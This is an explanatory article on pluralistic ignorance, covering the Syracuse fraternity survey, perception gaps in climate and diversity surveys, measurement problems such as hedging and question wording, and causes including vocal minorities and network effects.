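# Pluralistic ignorance: how mistaken beliefs about what others think keep unwanted norms in place

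## What pluralistic ignorance is

Pluralistic ignorance is a shared, systematic error among members of a group about what its members privately think. In the best-known kind of case, most members reject a custom, but most also believe that the others accept it, so they all follow it. The American psychologist Floyd Allport described the error in 1924, and he and his student Daniel Katz named it in 1931. Researchers have since reported it in many settings, including student drinking on American campuses and Saudi men's views on women's work outside the home. The name is slightly misleading, because the group (the "plurality") is confidently wrong about where it stands rather than unsure, as *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the field, explains.

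### The fraternity survey

The standard example comes from Syracuse University in New York State. Katz and Allport gave the whole student body a long anonymous questionnaire in 1926 and reported on it in *Students' Attitudes* (1931). Rice's *Review of Students' Attitudes by Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport* gives the number of respondents as 3,510.

As psychologists usually tell it, most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting students from racial minorities, but they believed that most of their fellow members did object, and they voted to keep minority students out. The fraternities thus upheld a rule that most of their members did not want. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* gives this version of the story, and Richman's doctoral thesis, *A Study of Pluralistic Ignorance* (1973), gives much the same one. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) cite the survey as a case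 of people conforming to an opinion that they wrongly took for the norm.

Katz and Allport's 1931 book is hard to reconcile with this story. In the closing chapter, they reported that at most 5 per cent of the students were willing to admit Black students to close social relationships, and 7 to 9 per cent were willing to admit Chinese, Japanese and several other groups. Students often said that they excluded people out of regard for public opinion and their group's good name, not from personal feeling, but Katz and Allport suspected that this was an excuse. In the passage that introduces the term, transcribed in Murphy's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, they wrote that loyalty to the fraternity let members "rationalize their own personal prejudices under the cloak of a more liberal motive".

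The two versions are compatible if a member with no objection of his own still marked a group for exclusion on his fraternity's behalf. But Katz and Allport doubted that such a member really had no objection. They also seem to have had a somewhat different error in mind. On their account, the belief that everyone shares an attitude strengthens an attitude that most members already hold, as if 80 of 100 members wanted a group kept out and all of them believed that all 100 did. In the later retelling, most members do not hold the attitude but believe that most others do. The survey is therefore a clear illustration of what the term has come to mean, but weak evidence that pluralistic ignorance in that sense occurred at Syracuse.

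### The basic terms

In a hypothetical office of 100 people, the working day ends at half past five, but the custom is to stay until seven. On an ordinary evening, 90 people stay. Staying late is the *descriptive norm*, or what most people in a group do.

Now a researcher asks each of them in confidence whether the custom is a good one. Thirty say yes and 70 say no. These answers express their *private attitudes*. The *injunctive norm*, which is what most people in a group approve or disapprove of, is therefore against the custom. The researcher then asks each person how many of the 100 approve of it. Each reply is a *belief about others* (many papers say "second-order belief"), and the replies average 66. The *perception gap* is the average estimate of support minus the actual share who support the custom. Here it is 66 minus 30, or 36 percentage points.

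Anyone in the office can see how many people are still at their desks at half past six, so everyone is right about the descriptive norm (what people do). But they also infer the injunctive norm (what people approve of) from the occupied desks, and they get it wrong.

"Private" describes the conditions under which a person answers, not whether the answer is the person's one true opinion. Katz and Allport saw no justification for treating what a student tells a roommate as real and what the same student tells a professor as pure fiction. Both statements have a meaning in the student's behaviour, and much of life takes place in front of other people.

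Whether a person is mistaken about what others think depends on their *reference group*, the people whose conduct and approval matter to their decision. For a junior accountant, it might be the whole office or only the ten people on her team. If eight of those ten like staying late, she is right that most of her team approves, though she would be wrong to think the same of the whole office. A researcher who asks her about the office may record an error that does not affect when she goes home.

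### A property of groups

Only a group can be pluralistically ignorant, because the term requires that its members' errors tend in the same direction. Suppose that 30 people in the office approve of the custom, but half the office guesses 10 and the other half guesses 50. Everyone would be wrong by 20, but the average guess would be exactly right, so this would not be pluralistic ignorance.

Not all published definitions reflect this point. *Pluralistic ignorance*, a paper on the idea's uses in the study of organisations, defines it as an error in which an individual holds an opinion and mistakenly believes that others hold the opposite one, so a single mistaken person would qualify. Sargent and Newman (2021), in *Pluralistic Ignorance Research in Psychology*, require that group members wrongly believe others to be systematically different from themselves. That definition fits the 70 who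 dislike the late evenings but poorly fits the other 30, who also overestimate support for the custom but think that most people agree with them. Defining pluralistic ignorance by the perception gap includes both groups, which seems preferable because the misplaced confidence of the 30 may help keep the 70 quiet.

People must also be wrong about their own group. Richman describes a 1959 Puerto Rican survey in which Hill, Stycos and Back found that husbands wanted smaller families than their wives did, contrary to the ideal of machismo, and that the wives did not know this. Richman counts this as pluralistic ignorance, but the wives were wrong about their husbands rather than one another, so it is a borderline case unless one treats married couples as the group.

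### False consensus, and other ideas close by

The *false consensus effect* is people's tendency to assume that others are more like themselves than they are. A group can show both this effect and pluralistic ignorance, in which people think their own view is rarer than it is, even though the two sound like opposites. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* explains that they are different statistics. False consensus is a positive correlation, in which people who hold a view give higher estimates of how common it is than people who do not. Pluralistic ignorance is the difference between the group's average position and its members' average estimate of that position.

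In every row below, 30 people in the office approve of staying late and 70 disapprove. The rows differ only in people's guesses about how many approve.

| | Average guess of the 30 who approve | Average guess of the 70 who disapprove | Average guess of all 100 | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False consensus alone | 51 | 21 | 30 | 0 |
| Pluralistic ignorance alone | 66 | 66 | 66 | 36 |
| Both together | 80 | 60 | 66 | 36 |

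When both occur, people's own views make their guesses differ by 20 points, yet everyone greatly overestimates approval. Even the 70 who dislike the custom, and therefore guess lower, think that 60 people approve and that they are in the minority.

The review adds that false consensus produces no collective error, because the individual misjudgements cancel out. They do in the table's case of false consensus alone, but not always. Suppose everyone in the office believes that 60 per cent of people agree with them. The 30 who approve then guess that 60 per cent approve, and the 70 who disapprove guess that 40 per cent do. The average guess is 46 per cent, so projection alone produces a gap of 16 points. But the 70 still know that they are the majority, so the gap gives them no reason to stay silent. A perception gap matters most for conduct when it makes people misjudge which view the majority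 holds.

*False uniqueness* is the tendency to think oneself better than the average person at something desirable, such as driving or honesty. Like pluralistic ignorance, it involves a difference between self and others, but it is a flattering belief that one person can hold alone, and researchers do not usually trace it to anything that happens within a group. Older writers did not always separate the two. Richman lists a 1965 finding by the psychologist Roger Brown as pluralistic ignorance. Brown's students consistently guessed that they took risks at least as great as their fellow students did. Brown thought this was because they admired risk-taking and credited themselves with more of it, which looks closer to false uniqueness under the later distinction.

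*Preference falsification* means publicly expressing a view you don't privately hold. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term and built a theory of sudden political collapse on the idea. Preference falsification is a behavior and pluralistic ignorance is a mistaken belief, so each can occur without the other. A crowd may applaud a dictator because the police are watching, even though everyone in it knows that everyone else hates him. A group can also misjudge itself when nobody has lied. Richman recounts a study that the psychologist Theodore Newcomb published in 1961, in which 17 students who had never met moved into one house at the University of Michigan. After two days, Newcomb asked them how far a person should try to become close friends with others. Eleven chose fairly stand-offish answers, but only four of the 11 thought that most of the house would do the same. They had hardly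 had time to pretend anything to each other, and the error disappeared as they talked more.

The *spiral of silence*, a process described by the German opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, can lead a group into pluralistic ignorance and keep it there. A vocal minority looks like the majority, so the real majority, afraid of isolation, falls silent or joins in. Meeting more people then does not correct the mistaken impression, because those people are now behaving like the minority. Noelle-Neumann thought that such a spiral could hold a society only for a limited time.

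### From Allport to segregation

Writers usually cite Allport's 1924 textbook *Social Psychology* for pluralistic ignorance, but the term does not appear in it. Allport wrote instead of an "illusion of universality of opinions". According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, he traced the illusion to people's need to know the habits and feelings of those around them to live together, and to their having to infer these from limited and possibly misleading evidence.

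Another of Allport's students, Richard Schanck, applied the idea outside the university in a 1932 study. He got to know the residents of a small town in New York State well enough for them to tell him their views in confidence. According to Richman, he compared these private views with the residents' public conduct, and also asked how many others they thought shared their public attitudes. On several issues, the townspeople mistook the opinions of a Mrs Salt, the minister's outspoken daughter, for the town's, when only a minority agreed with her. Because Schanck knew the residents well, he probably learned views that a questionnaire would have missed, but readers have to rely on his judgement of which view was the private one. Katz and Schanck later summarised the idea in words that most accounts still repeat: "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes".

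Surveys about race gave the idea firmer support. In 1961 the sociologists Warren Breed and Thomas Ktsanes published two surveys from the American South, one of a Protestant congregation about admitting Black members and one of New Orleans residents about desegregating the city's schools. Respondents gave their own view and estimated everyone else's. Richman reports that the estimates erred towards the older belief, and that people who favoured change guessed more accurately than people who opposed it. The same pattern appears in the office example when both effects operate, because everyone overestimates support for the old custom but those who dislike it do so by less. The evidence for two other predictions was weaker. Better-educated respondents were more accurate in the congregation but not in the city, and the error was not larger in the larger group.

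The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman then found, in work published from 1975 onwards, that white Americans overestimated how many other whites supported segregation. Many had changed their own views but believed that other whites had not. James Fields and Howard Schuman argued in 1976 that this mistake led people to go along with discrimination they no longer privately supported. Researchers call this pattern, in which people's attitudes change before their beliefs about each other's attitudes do, a conservative lag. In a 1986 paper excerpted by the blog Fickle Ears (2022), Paul Sniderman and Philip Tetlock wrote that only a minority of Americans favoured strict segregation, but that people overestimated the size of that minority, often by a factor of two or more. Racially intolerant people therefore thought more people agreed with them than actually did, while tolerant people thought fewer did.

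The mistake's effect on behaviour is less certain. *Barriers to the Racial Integration of Neighborhoods*, which reports on a 1976 study of metropolitan Detroit, lists white residents' ignorance of other whites' changing values as one of several reasons for the city's continued segregation. It suggests that white flight "might" have changed if everyone, especially estate agents and lenders, had known how many whites would accept Black neighbours. That is a reasonable conjecture, but a survey that finds both a false belief and a persistent practice cannot show how much of the practice the belief explains.

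Such gaps persist. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *What If Most Americans Are Pro-Diversity After All?* (2025) summarises surveys in which average agreement with pro-diversity statements was about 60 to 80 per cent, while respondents' average estimates of other Americans' agreement were about 40 to 60 per cent. Every demographic group the researchers measured underestimated agreement. But because the estimates were close to half, many respondents were underestimating the size of a majority rather than mistaking it for a small minority.

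### Norms people reject and norms they find costly

People can resent what a norm requires of them and still want to keep it, as most people do with paying taxes. Suppose the office serves clients in a later time zone. Asked privately, 70 of the 100 might say they would rather be home by six, while 80 say the office should stay open until seven. Telling them that 70 colleagues would also rather be home would change little, because no one was mistaken about whether the custom deserved support. A norm's survival is puzzling only when most members would privately abolish it, and only then could learning what others think remove the reason for obeying it.

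In practice, it can be hard to tell whether someone privately supports a norm. A fraternity member might have had nothing against Black or Jewish students but still have wanted them kept out to protect his fraternity's standing with people who objected to them. He would count as an opponent of the rule excluding them if researchers asked only about his personal feelings, but he might count as a supporter if they asked whether the rule should stand.

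## How the gap is measured, and whether it is real

Suppose that *n* members of a group guess what percentage of the group holds a view. If *T* is the true percentage and *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are their guesses, then

perception gap = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n* − *T*

The gap is positive when people overestimate support, as in the office, and negative when they underestimate it. Some researchers subtract in the opposite order, so underestimates come out positive.

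### The 125-country climate survey

In 2024, the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk published one of the largest measurements of the gap. They surveyed 129,902 people in 125 countries, which together hold 92 per cent of the world's population, according to the project's website, IZA's *Global Climate Change Survey*. The polling company Gallup asked their questions in its World Poll in 2021 and 2022. Each country's sample was a random selection of residents aged 15 and over, usually about 1,000 people, according to a University of Bonn press release, *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024). Interviewers telephoned people in high-income countries and visited them in low-income ones.

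The interviewers asked respondents whether they would be willing to contribute 1 per cent of household income every month to fight global warming, and then what percentage of others in the country would be willing to do so. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) give the wording of the first question and the results in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. Worldwide, 69 per cent said yes, but the average guess was 43 per cent, so the perception gap was 43 − 69 = −26 percentage points.

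People underestimated willingness in all 125 countries. The average underestimate, with each country weighted equally, was 28.7 points. People in Thailand underestimated it by 12 points and people in Guinea by 44.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that most people would pay, and that most of them are surrounded by people who think only a minority would. But the 69% may be too high because people misreport their own views, the 43% may be too low because of how people estimate percentages, and both may depend on how the questions were worded.

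### Whether people report their own views truthfully

People had a reason to exaggerate, because "yes" was the respectable answer and committed them to nothing. In the same survey, 86 per cent said that people in their country should try to fight global warming. But exaggeration could explain the whole gap only if 26 of every 69 people who said yes had answered untruthfully.

A *list experiment* can test for this kind of misreporting. Suppose a company of 1,000 people has the same custom of staying late as the office, and employees may be afraid to criticise it. A researcher splits them at random into two groups of 500. Each person in one group reads four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work" and "I drink coffee every day", and reports how many are true of them, without saying which. Each person in the other group does the same with those four statements and a fifth, "I would like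 the custom of staying late to end."

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between their average counts should come from the extra statement. If the average is 2.1 items without it and 2.9 with it, the difference of 0.8 means that about 80 per cent of employees want the custom to end. The researcher learns this without learning what any particular employee thinks.

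The researcher then compares the result with answers to a direct question. If the list experiment puts support for the change at 80 per cent but only 40 per cent admit to wanting it when asked directly, half of the custom's opponents are hiding their view. There is little sign of concealment if the two figures match. Economists who ran a list experiment on Saudi men's views of women working outside the home, for instance, found roughly as much support as direct questions had.

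The method does not protect people for whom all five statements are true, because answering "five" reveals their secret. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of the same person. They also have to assume that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people count the others. The estimates are imprecise too. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, the company's estimate of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, compared with about 2.5 points for a direct question put to all 1,000. A list experiment of this size could therefore detect concealment of 40 points but not of 5.

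It also cannot detect people who sincerely expect to do something and then don't. Kevin Tiede of the University of Erfurt and colleagues studied the difference between what people say they will do and what they do, in surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026), an article on the climate news site Carbon Brief, describes the work. In one survey, 37 per cent of participants said they were willing to donate 1 per cent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4 per cent did so when they had the chance. On average, participants guessed that 34 per cent had said yes, which was nearly right, and that 23 per cent had donated, which was far too high.

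Tiede warned against comparing the two figures too directly, because more people might have given if they had had longer to decide or a choice of charity. A person can also favour a cause and still prefer to keep the money. But the result exposes an ambiguity in the 125-country survey, which asked respondents to guess how many others "are willing" to contribute. Some may have taken this to mean how many would actually pay, in which case 43 per cent may not be an underestimate. The survey is good evidence that people underestimate how many others say they would contribute, but much weaker evidence that they underestimate how many actually would contribute.

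### Guessing towards the middle

Even if everyone reports their own view truthfully, the guesses may mislead. People who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess something moderate. Suppose that everyone in a group has an accurate impression of the others but gives it only half the weight, and gives the other half to a starting guess of 50:

estimate = 0.5 × truth + 0.5 × 50

People then guess 65 per cent when the true figure is 80, and 35 per cent when it is 20. Both guesses are off by 15 points, even though nobody has hidden an opinion or misread anyone's behaviour. A researcher who asked only about popular views would find that people underestimated support for all of them, and might well report pluralistic ignorance.

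Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, argue that hedging of this kind is reasonable. An American who has met almost no Cambodian Americans might suspect that this experience is unrepresentative, since most groups that people think about are larger, and so guess a higher figure. In survey data from 14 countries, they found that people overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones, largely regardless of which groups they were. Their model applies the weights to log-odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion:

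log-odds of estimate = γ × log-odds of truth + (1 − γ) × log-odds of starting guess

Here γ is the weight people give to their own information. With γ at 0.5 and a starting guess of 50 per cent, a true 80 per cent becomes 67 per cent. The simpler formula gives 65 per cent, which is close enough for the examples that follow.

Marghetis, Guay and colleagues (2018), in *The psychophysics of society*, tested the idea on individuals. They asked 400 Americans to estimate the sizes of 24 groups, including some unlikely to arouse prejudice, such as people living east of the Mississippi. On average, participants overestimated all 14 groups that made up less than half of the population and underestimated all 10 that made up more. The model, which assumed that everyone had perfect information and then hedged, cut the error by at least half. As the model predicts, people who knew less about politics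 or were worse with numbers hedged more.

The model can reverse the apparent direction of a mistake. About 88 per cent of American adults had a high-school diploma, and participants guessed 73 per cent on average, which looks like an underestimate. But under the model, perfectly informed people who hedged as much as the participants would have guessed 69 per cent, so the participants' underlying impression was probably a little too high.

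Even if nobody hedges, random errors can pull average guesses towards the middle of any scale with fixed ends, as *Unrealistic comparative optimism* explains. When the truth is 95 per cent, a guess can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low.

Research on attitudes shows signs of the same pattern. Tiede and colleagues found that people underestimated support for popular climate policies and overestimated support for unpopular ones. Hedging might also explain much of the gap in the American surveys about diversity, where average estimates were close to half.

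Hedging towards 50 cannot turn 69 into 43, however, if people start from 50. The formula above gives 59.5, and putting more weight on the starting guess brings the estimate closer to 50 but never below it. Something else must explain an average guess on the opposite side of 50 from the truth. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) reports another example, in which 67 per cent of Americans supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies but the average guess was 37. The 125-country survey also seems to include countries where half of the respondents or fewer were willing to contribute, since Powdthavee and Geiger treat such countries separately in one of their tests. Hedging towards 50 would make people there overestimate willingness, but they underestimated it too.

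A lower starting guess could produce the estimate of 43. If people give their information half the weight and start from 17, the estimate is 0.5 × 69 + 0.5 × 17 = 43. If they give it only a third of the weight, a starting guess of 30 is enough. A weight of one third and a starting guess of 32.5 reproduce both average guesses in the WWF survey (34 when the truth was 37, and 23 when it was 4), and would turn 69 into about 45. This may be luck, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points and the two surveys asked different things. Still, hedging remains a serious explanation for the climate gap.

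Much then depends on where a low starting guess comes from. It might come from a habit of thinking about percentages. Landy and colleagues point out that proportions should in principle average 50 per cent, because every group has a complement (Asian Americans and everyone else, for example), but that people may think more often about minorities. The low guess might instead come from a pessimistic belief about how many people would give up money for the climate. In that case the misperception is real, and hedging only describes how it enters the guess. The starting guess also seems to vary with the question, which is a reason to doubt that a single numerical habit explains everything. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, participants guessed that about two-thirds of others shared their answers, over most of the range of actual agreement.

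Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking a random half of respondents how many people would refuse to contribute. The true figure is 31 per cent if everyone answers yes or no. The table shows the average guess to expect under each possibility. The two rows about hedging assume that respondents put half the weight on the truth.

| What people are doing | Guess at the share who would contribute | Guess at the share who would refuse |
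|---|---|---|
| Hedging towards 50 on any question | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| Hedging towards 17 on any question | 43 | 24 |
| Believing that most others are unwilling | 43 | 57 |

The two answers will add up to much less than 100 if a low starting guess is only a habit with numbers, but they should add up to about 100 if it is a belief about other people. A related worry is that Americans might guess high support for any position a researcher puts to them. Isenberg (2023), in *Misperceived Norms About Diversity and Inclusion*, ran a study to address this and reports evidence against it.

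Another approach is to vary how sure people can be. The experiments in *Scaling Uncertainty in Visual Perception and Estimation Tasks* did this with estimates of dots. For attitudes, researchers could show people the answers of five or 50 randomly chosen members of their group before they guess the group's views. If hedging fully explains the gap, the larger sample should reduce both overestimates and underestimates.

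Laboratory researchers can also set the true proportion that participants estimate. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, applied the hedging account to Americans' inflated estimates of minorities. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, replied that hedging could not explain some of their results from experiments with displays of Black and white faces. When 45 per cent of the faces were Black, participants' average estimate was above 50 per cent. Hedging towards a starting guess suited to a minority would not push estimates that high. Participants also overestimated Black faces by more than white ones when each made up 25 per cent of a display. Kardosh and Sklar think that minority faces stand out and stay in memory, though they accept that people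 also hedge. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, had already questioned the social part of this explanation, because people also overestimate the share of blue marbles when most of the marbles are red.

A gap that comes from hedging may still affect behaviour. If an employee's best guess is that 65 per cent of her colleagues oppose the custom, when 80 per cent do, she may act on her guess. But if she has a strong sense that nearly everyone opposes it, and becomes cautious only when asked for a number, she may act on that impression instead. Her survey answer would be the same in both cases, so researchers would also have to observe what she does.

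### How the wording changes the gap

The size of a gap also depends on what researchers ask and where. In the 11-country climate study, people underestimated how many others believed that humans cause climate change. The gap was 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil.

How the same answers are grouped can matter even more. In 2025 Gallup interviewed more than 143,000 people in 140 countries for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, which published the results in *Alone together* (2026). Interviewers asked whether climate change was a very serious threat to people in the country over the next 20 years, a somewhat serious one or no threat at all, and then asked what "most people" in the country thought. Worldwide, 75 per cent considered it at least somewhat serious, and 75 per cent said that most others did. But only 40 per cent considered it very serious, and 31 per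 cent said that most others did. The corresponding figures for "very serious" were 49 and 20 per cent in high-income countries, and 51 and 10 per cent in the United States.

These differences are not perception gaps as defined here, because nobody estimated a percentage. If 60 per cent of a country considered the threat very serious and everyone knew this, everyone would say that most people do. The figures would then be 60 and 100, although nobody was mistaken. The American difference of 41 points is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Only a bare majority chose "very serious", so the 64 per cent who thought that most Americans would say "somewhat serious" were not far wrong. Portugal, where the figures were 66 and 24 per cent, is a clearer case of error.

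Lloyd's Register Foundation also reports that 66 per cent of people who answered both questions gave the same answer for themselves and for most others. It concludes from this that most adults across Asia judge their compatriots' concern accurately. But matching answers show only that people think most others agree with them, and they could be wrong.

The form of the question affected the results in *(Mis)estimation of the modal number of desired sexual partners* (Shapiro, Peters and Ahrens, 2024). The researchers asked heterosexual Americans aged 18 to 29 how many sexual partners they would ideally like over the next 30 years. The most common answer was one, which 40 per cent of the men aged 18 to 23 gave. Yet none of those men predicted that one would be their age group's most common answer. The average for the same men was more than 500, because one of them wanted 20,000 partners, so anyone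 estimating the average instead of the most common answer had good reason to guess high. The researchers therefore asked people in a second study to estimate how many would give each answer. They still underestimated the share who wanted one partner, which suggests that the mistake was not just a misunderstanding of the question.

### Whose views, and what a good guess earns

People may judge the views of their own reference group much more accurately than those of millions of strangers across a country. Researchers can check by asking each respondent how common a view is among their friends, in their town and in their country, and then measuring how common it actually is in each group. If the gap disappears among friends, the national error may do little to stop people from speaking up around them, though it could still affect how they vote. National averages can also hide large regional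 differences. Powdthavee and Geiger cite earlier work in which Americans' underestimates of support for climate policy ranged from about 10 points in some regions to more than 30 in others. Some researchers divide the reference group in other ways. In the 60-country study of gender attitudes, they asked about men's and women's views separately.

Respondents with nothing to gain from accuracy may say the first number that comes to mind, or guess low to complain about other people. If either habit produces the gap, the gap should shrink among respondents randomly chosen to be paid for good guesses, who make up half the sample. But payment should not stop unsure people from hedging, because it gives them no new information and a hedged guess may be the one most likely to win the money.

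Researchers who pay for accurate guesses must also decide which answer is right, which could help settle what the 43 per cent in the climate survey means. In a study like the one with WWF, they could pay some participants for correctly guessing how many people said they would donate, and others for correctly guessing how many did. If the first group guessed accurately, the original gap probably arose because people were guessing what others would do rather than what they said they would do. If the first group's guesses were still far too low, people would be wrong about what others say, even when paid to get it right.

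## How people come to misjudge what others think

People can't see each other's attitudes, so they infer them from what others say and do. These inferences can be wrong because the people they observe may be unlike the rest of the group, or may act in ways that don't match what they think.

Dale Miller, the Stanford psychologist who wrote *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, distinguishes two kinds of group by how much their members see of one another. In a town, a profession or a country, members see only some of the others, and an unrepresentative few can mislead them. The sociologist Robert Merton had this kind of group in mind when he described pluralistic ignorance as common where members can barely observe one another. In a lecture hall or a committee room, everyone can see everyone else. Miller argues that seeing one another misleads these groups, because each member puts on a calm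 or agreeable face and takes the other faces to be sincere.

### Reading the same behaviour in two ways

*When Social Comparison Goes Awry* (Miller and McFarland, 2024), a chapter first published in 1991, describes a professor who pauses during a complicated lecture to ask for questions. Nearly everyone is lost, but no one raises a hand because no one wants to look foolish. Each student knows that embarrassment kept her own hand down, yet she takes the same behaviour in everyone else as a sign that they have understood.

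In an experiment that two psychologists published in 1987, participants received a confusing assignment and could ask the experimenter for help. Those who admitted that fear of embarrassment had stopped them from asking thought that the others had not asked because the others understood the assignment.

Miller offers two explanations. One is that people cannot see their own faces. A confused student overestimates how much of her confusion shows, a mistake psychologists call the *illusion of transparency*. In experiments that Thomas Gilovich and colleagues published in 1998, people thought their lies were easier to detect than they were. They also underestimated how well they could hide that they were drinking something disgusting. Because the student thinks she looks baffled and sees that everyone else looks composed, she concludes that she is the only one who is confused.

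The other explanation works even if a student knows that she looks just like everyone else. People feel their own fear of embarrassment but have much less evidence of other people's, so they believe they are more bashful and self-conscious than average. A student who thinks she is unusually shy will assume that others are silent for different reasons. Nicole Shelton and Jennifer Richeson reported a similar asymmetry in 2005 among Black and white students, who said they would like more contact with each other. Each group attributed its own reluctance to fear of rejection and the other group's to lack of interest.

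In 1970, Bibb Latané and John Darley used pluralistic ignorance to help explain why a bystander in a group is less likely to help a victim than a bystander who is alone. Nobody wants to be the first to panic over nothing, so each witness tries to look calm while deciding what to do. Each then sees that the others look calm and infers that they have judged the situation harmless, a mistake that a lone witness can't make. But Latané and Darley also thought that people in a group feel less responsible for acting and may doubt whether acting would work, so a group's failure to help doesn't by itself show that its members misread one another.

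Philosophers disagree about whether the student in the lecture is being unreasonable. Jens Christian Bjerring and two colleagues argued in 2014 that such beliefs are often rational, because what a person sees many others do can outweigh what she knows about herself. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* replies that the two kinds of evidence should not be weighed against each other in this way. If a table looks red and a sales clerk says that a red lamp is shining on it, the clerk's remark is not evidence that the table is some other colour, but it removes the reason for trusting how the table looks. Similarly, a student who knows that her own composure is fake has a reason to distrust composure as evidence, so she should suspend judgement about the others. Believing that she is unusually shy does not justify taking their composure at face value, because her own fear is not evidence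 of how much fear other people feel.

This seems right as a point about evidence, and people seem able to reason this way when the motive for pretending is obvious. In an experiment in *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, participants predicted how speakers would privately judge and publicly vote on two designs, one blue and one yellow. The "popular" condition gave the speakers a social reason to favour yellow, and participants expected them to lean slightly towards yellow in public while still preferring blue in private. In the "anonymous" condition, participants expected no such split. But these participants were onlookers, whereas a student in the lecture has to make the same allowance while managing her own embarrassment. The embarrassment of the people around her is also much less obvious than pressure from a popular figure.

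### The loudest members

In larger groups, a sincere minority can mislead everyone by being easier to notice. Charles Korte reported in 1972 that students at Vassar College, which then had a strongly liberal reputation, overestimated how liberal their fellow students were on many social and political issues. He attributed this to a conspicuous and vocal minority, the most liberal students and staff.

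A conservative lag could account for the American surveys on segregation, but it does not easily explain the results at Vassar, where students overestimated how progressive their peers were. Korte proposed that whichever side of an issue matches a group's known values, conservative or liberal, gets louder and more frequent support.

Prison studies found that guards and inmates both made this mistake. Members of each group thought they were more sympathetic to the other group than their peers were. John Klofas and Hans Toch reported in 1982 that the most hard-line members of each group were likely to see themselves as its spokesmen. Stanton Wheeler had noted in 1961 that inmates hostile to the staff tended to reach positions of influence. Moderates also contributed to the mistake by hiding their views. Kelsey Kauffman found that many officers sometimes felt sympathy for inmates but acted cold,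 partly because they feared rejection by other officers. A new guard would therefore hear too much from the hardliners and also see moderates acting like them.

One person can sometimes mislead a whole group about what its members think. James Kitts studied a vegetarian student residence whose members misjudged one another's support for strict food rules, and he traced part of the error to one very visible resident, the "vegan fascist". The minister's daughter in Schanck's small town seems to have had a similar effect.

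Holding a visible position can also change how people behave. Donald Willower and John Packard found in 1972 that few schoolteachers favoured a strict, distrustful approach to controlling pupils, but most believed that most of their colleagues did. The researchers suggested that teachers felt obliged to present a united front. Miller adds that people in such positions need not be lying, because someone who speaks as a member of a group tends to express what the group stands for. If so, even a spokesman chosen at random would give a misleading impression of the members' private views.

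These explanations are plausible, but researchers mostly arrived at them after finding a gap and looking for its cause. Miller complains that researchers come across cases of pluralistic ignorance by accident far more often than they predict them. An unrepresentative sample also misleads people only if they fail to notice that it is unrepresentative or don't adjust enough for it.

### Who knows whom

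Some people are more visible because they know more people. This can mislead members of a group about what the group thinks, even if everyone speaks honestly and equally often.

In the office where people stay late, a team of 15 might have three members who like the custom and 12 who dislike it. The three organise the team's work, so each of them talks regularly with the other two and with eight of the 12. Each of the 12 talks with two organisers and one colleague who also dislikes the custom.

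| | Number of people | Contacts each | Contacts who like staying late | Share of contacts who like it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, who like it | 3 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Others, who dislike it | 12 | 3 | 2 | 67% |

If everyone assumes their contacts are typical, the average guess is (3 × 20 + 12 × 67) / 15, or about 57 per cent. The true figure is 20 per cent, so the perception gap is 37 points. All 12 people who dislike the custom think most of the team likes it. Network researchers call this the *majority illusion*.

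The illusion arises because a person with 10 contacts appears in 10 people's samples, while a person with three appears in only three. If person *i* has *d*ᵢ contacts, and *x*ᵢ is 1 for someone who likes the custom and 0 for someone who does not, then

share of all sightings = (*d*₁*x*₁ + … + *d*ₙ*x*ₙ) / (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₙ)

Here that share is 30 / 66, or 45 per cent, from only 20 per cent of the people. The average guess is even higher because the people with the fewest contacts have samples made up mostly of organisers.

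The same network can also make a view seem rarer than it is. If the three organisers disliked the custom and three of the other 12 liked it, the average guess would fall to about 11 per cent. If everyone had the same number of contacts, the average guess would be exactly right, even if like-minded people talked mainly to each other. Such sorting would produce false consensus but no perception gap. The gap therefore requires people's opinions to be correlated with how many contacts they have. This is fairly likely in an office where managers set the hours, but the arithmetic doesn't show how often the illusion occurs, only that it can.

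### What platforms show

Social media users differ greatly in how much they post and in how many people see their posts. *Perception and misperception of social corrections* (Abumalloh, Halabi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kumar and colleagues that followed 929,000 Reddit accounts that had posted toxic comments. Such accounts made up 3 per cent of active accounts but produced 33 per cent of the content, or about 16 times as much per account as the rest. A reader who assumed that every post came from a different person, and judged each account by its worst comments, would think that a third of users were toxic, 11 times the true share.

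The way a platform ranks posts can add to the distortion. Milli and colleagues, cited by Abumalloh and colleagues, found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking promoted emotionally intense posts and posts hostile to other groups. Miller's review, citing 2023 work by William Brady and colleagues, says that a minority of politically extreme users create most of the political content people see. Extreme posts also attract more attention, which gives people a reason to write them. A moderate user may therefore write little, sound less moderate when she does write, and reach fewer readers than an extremist.

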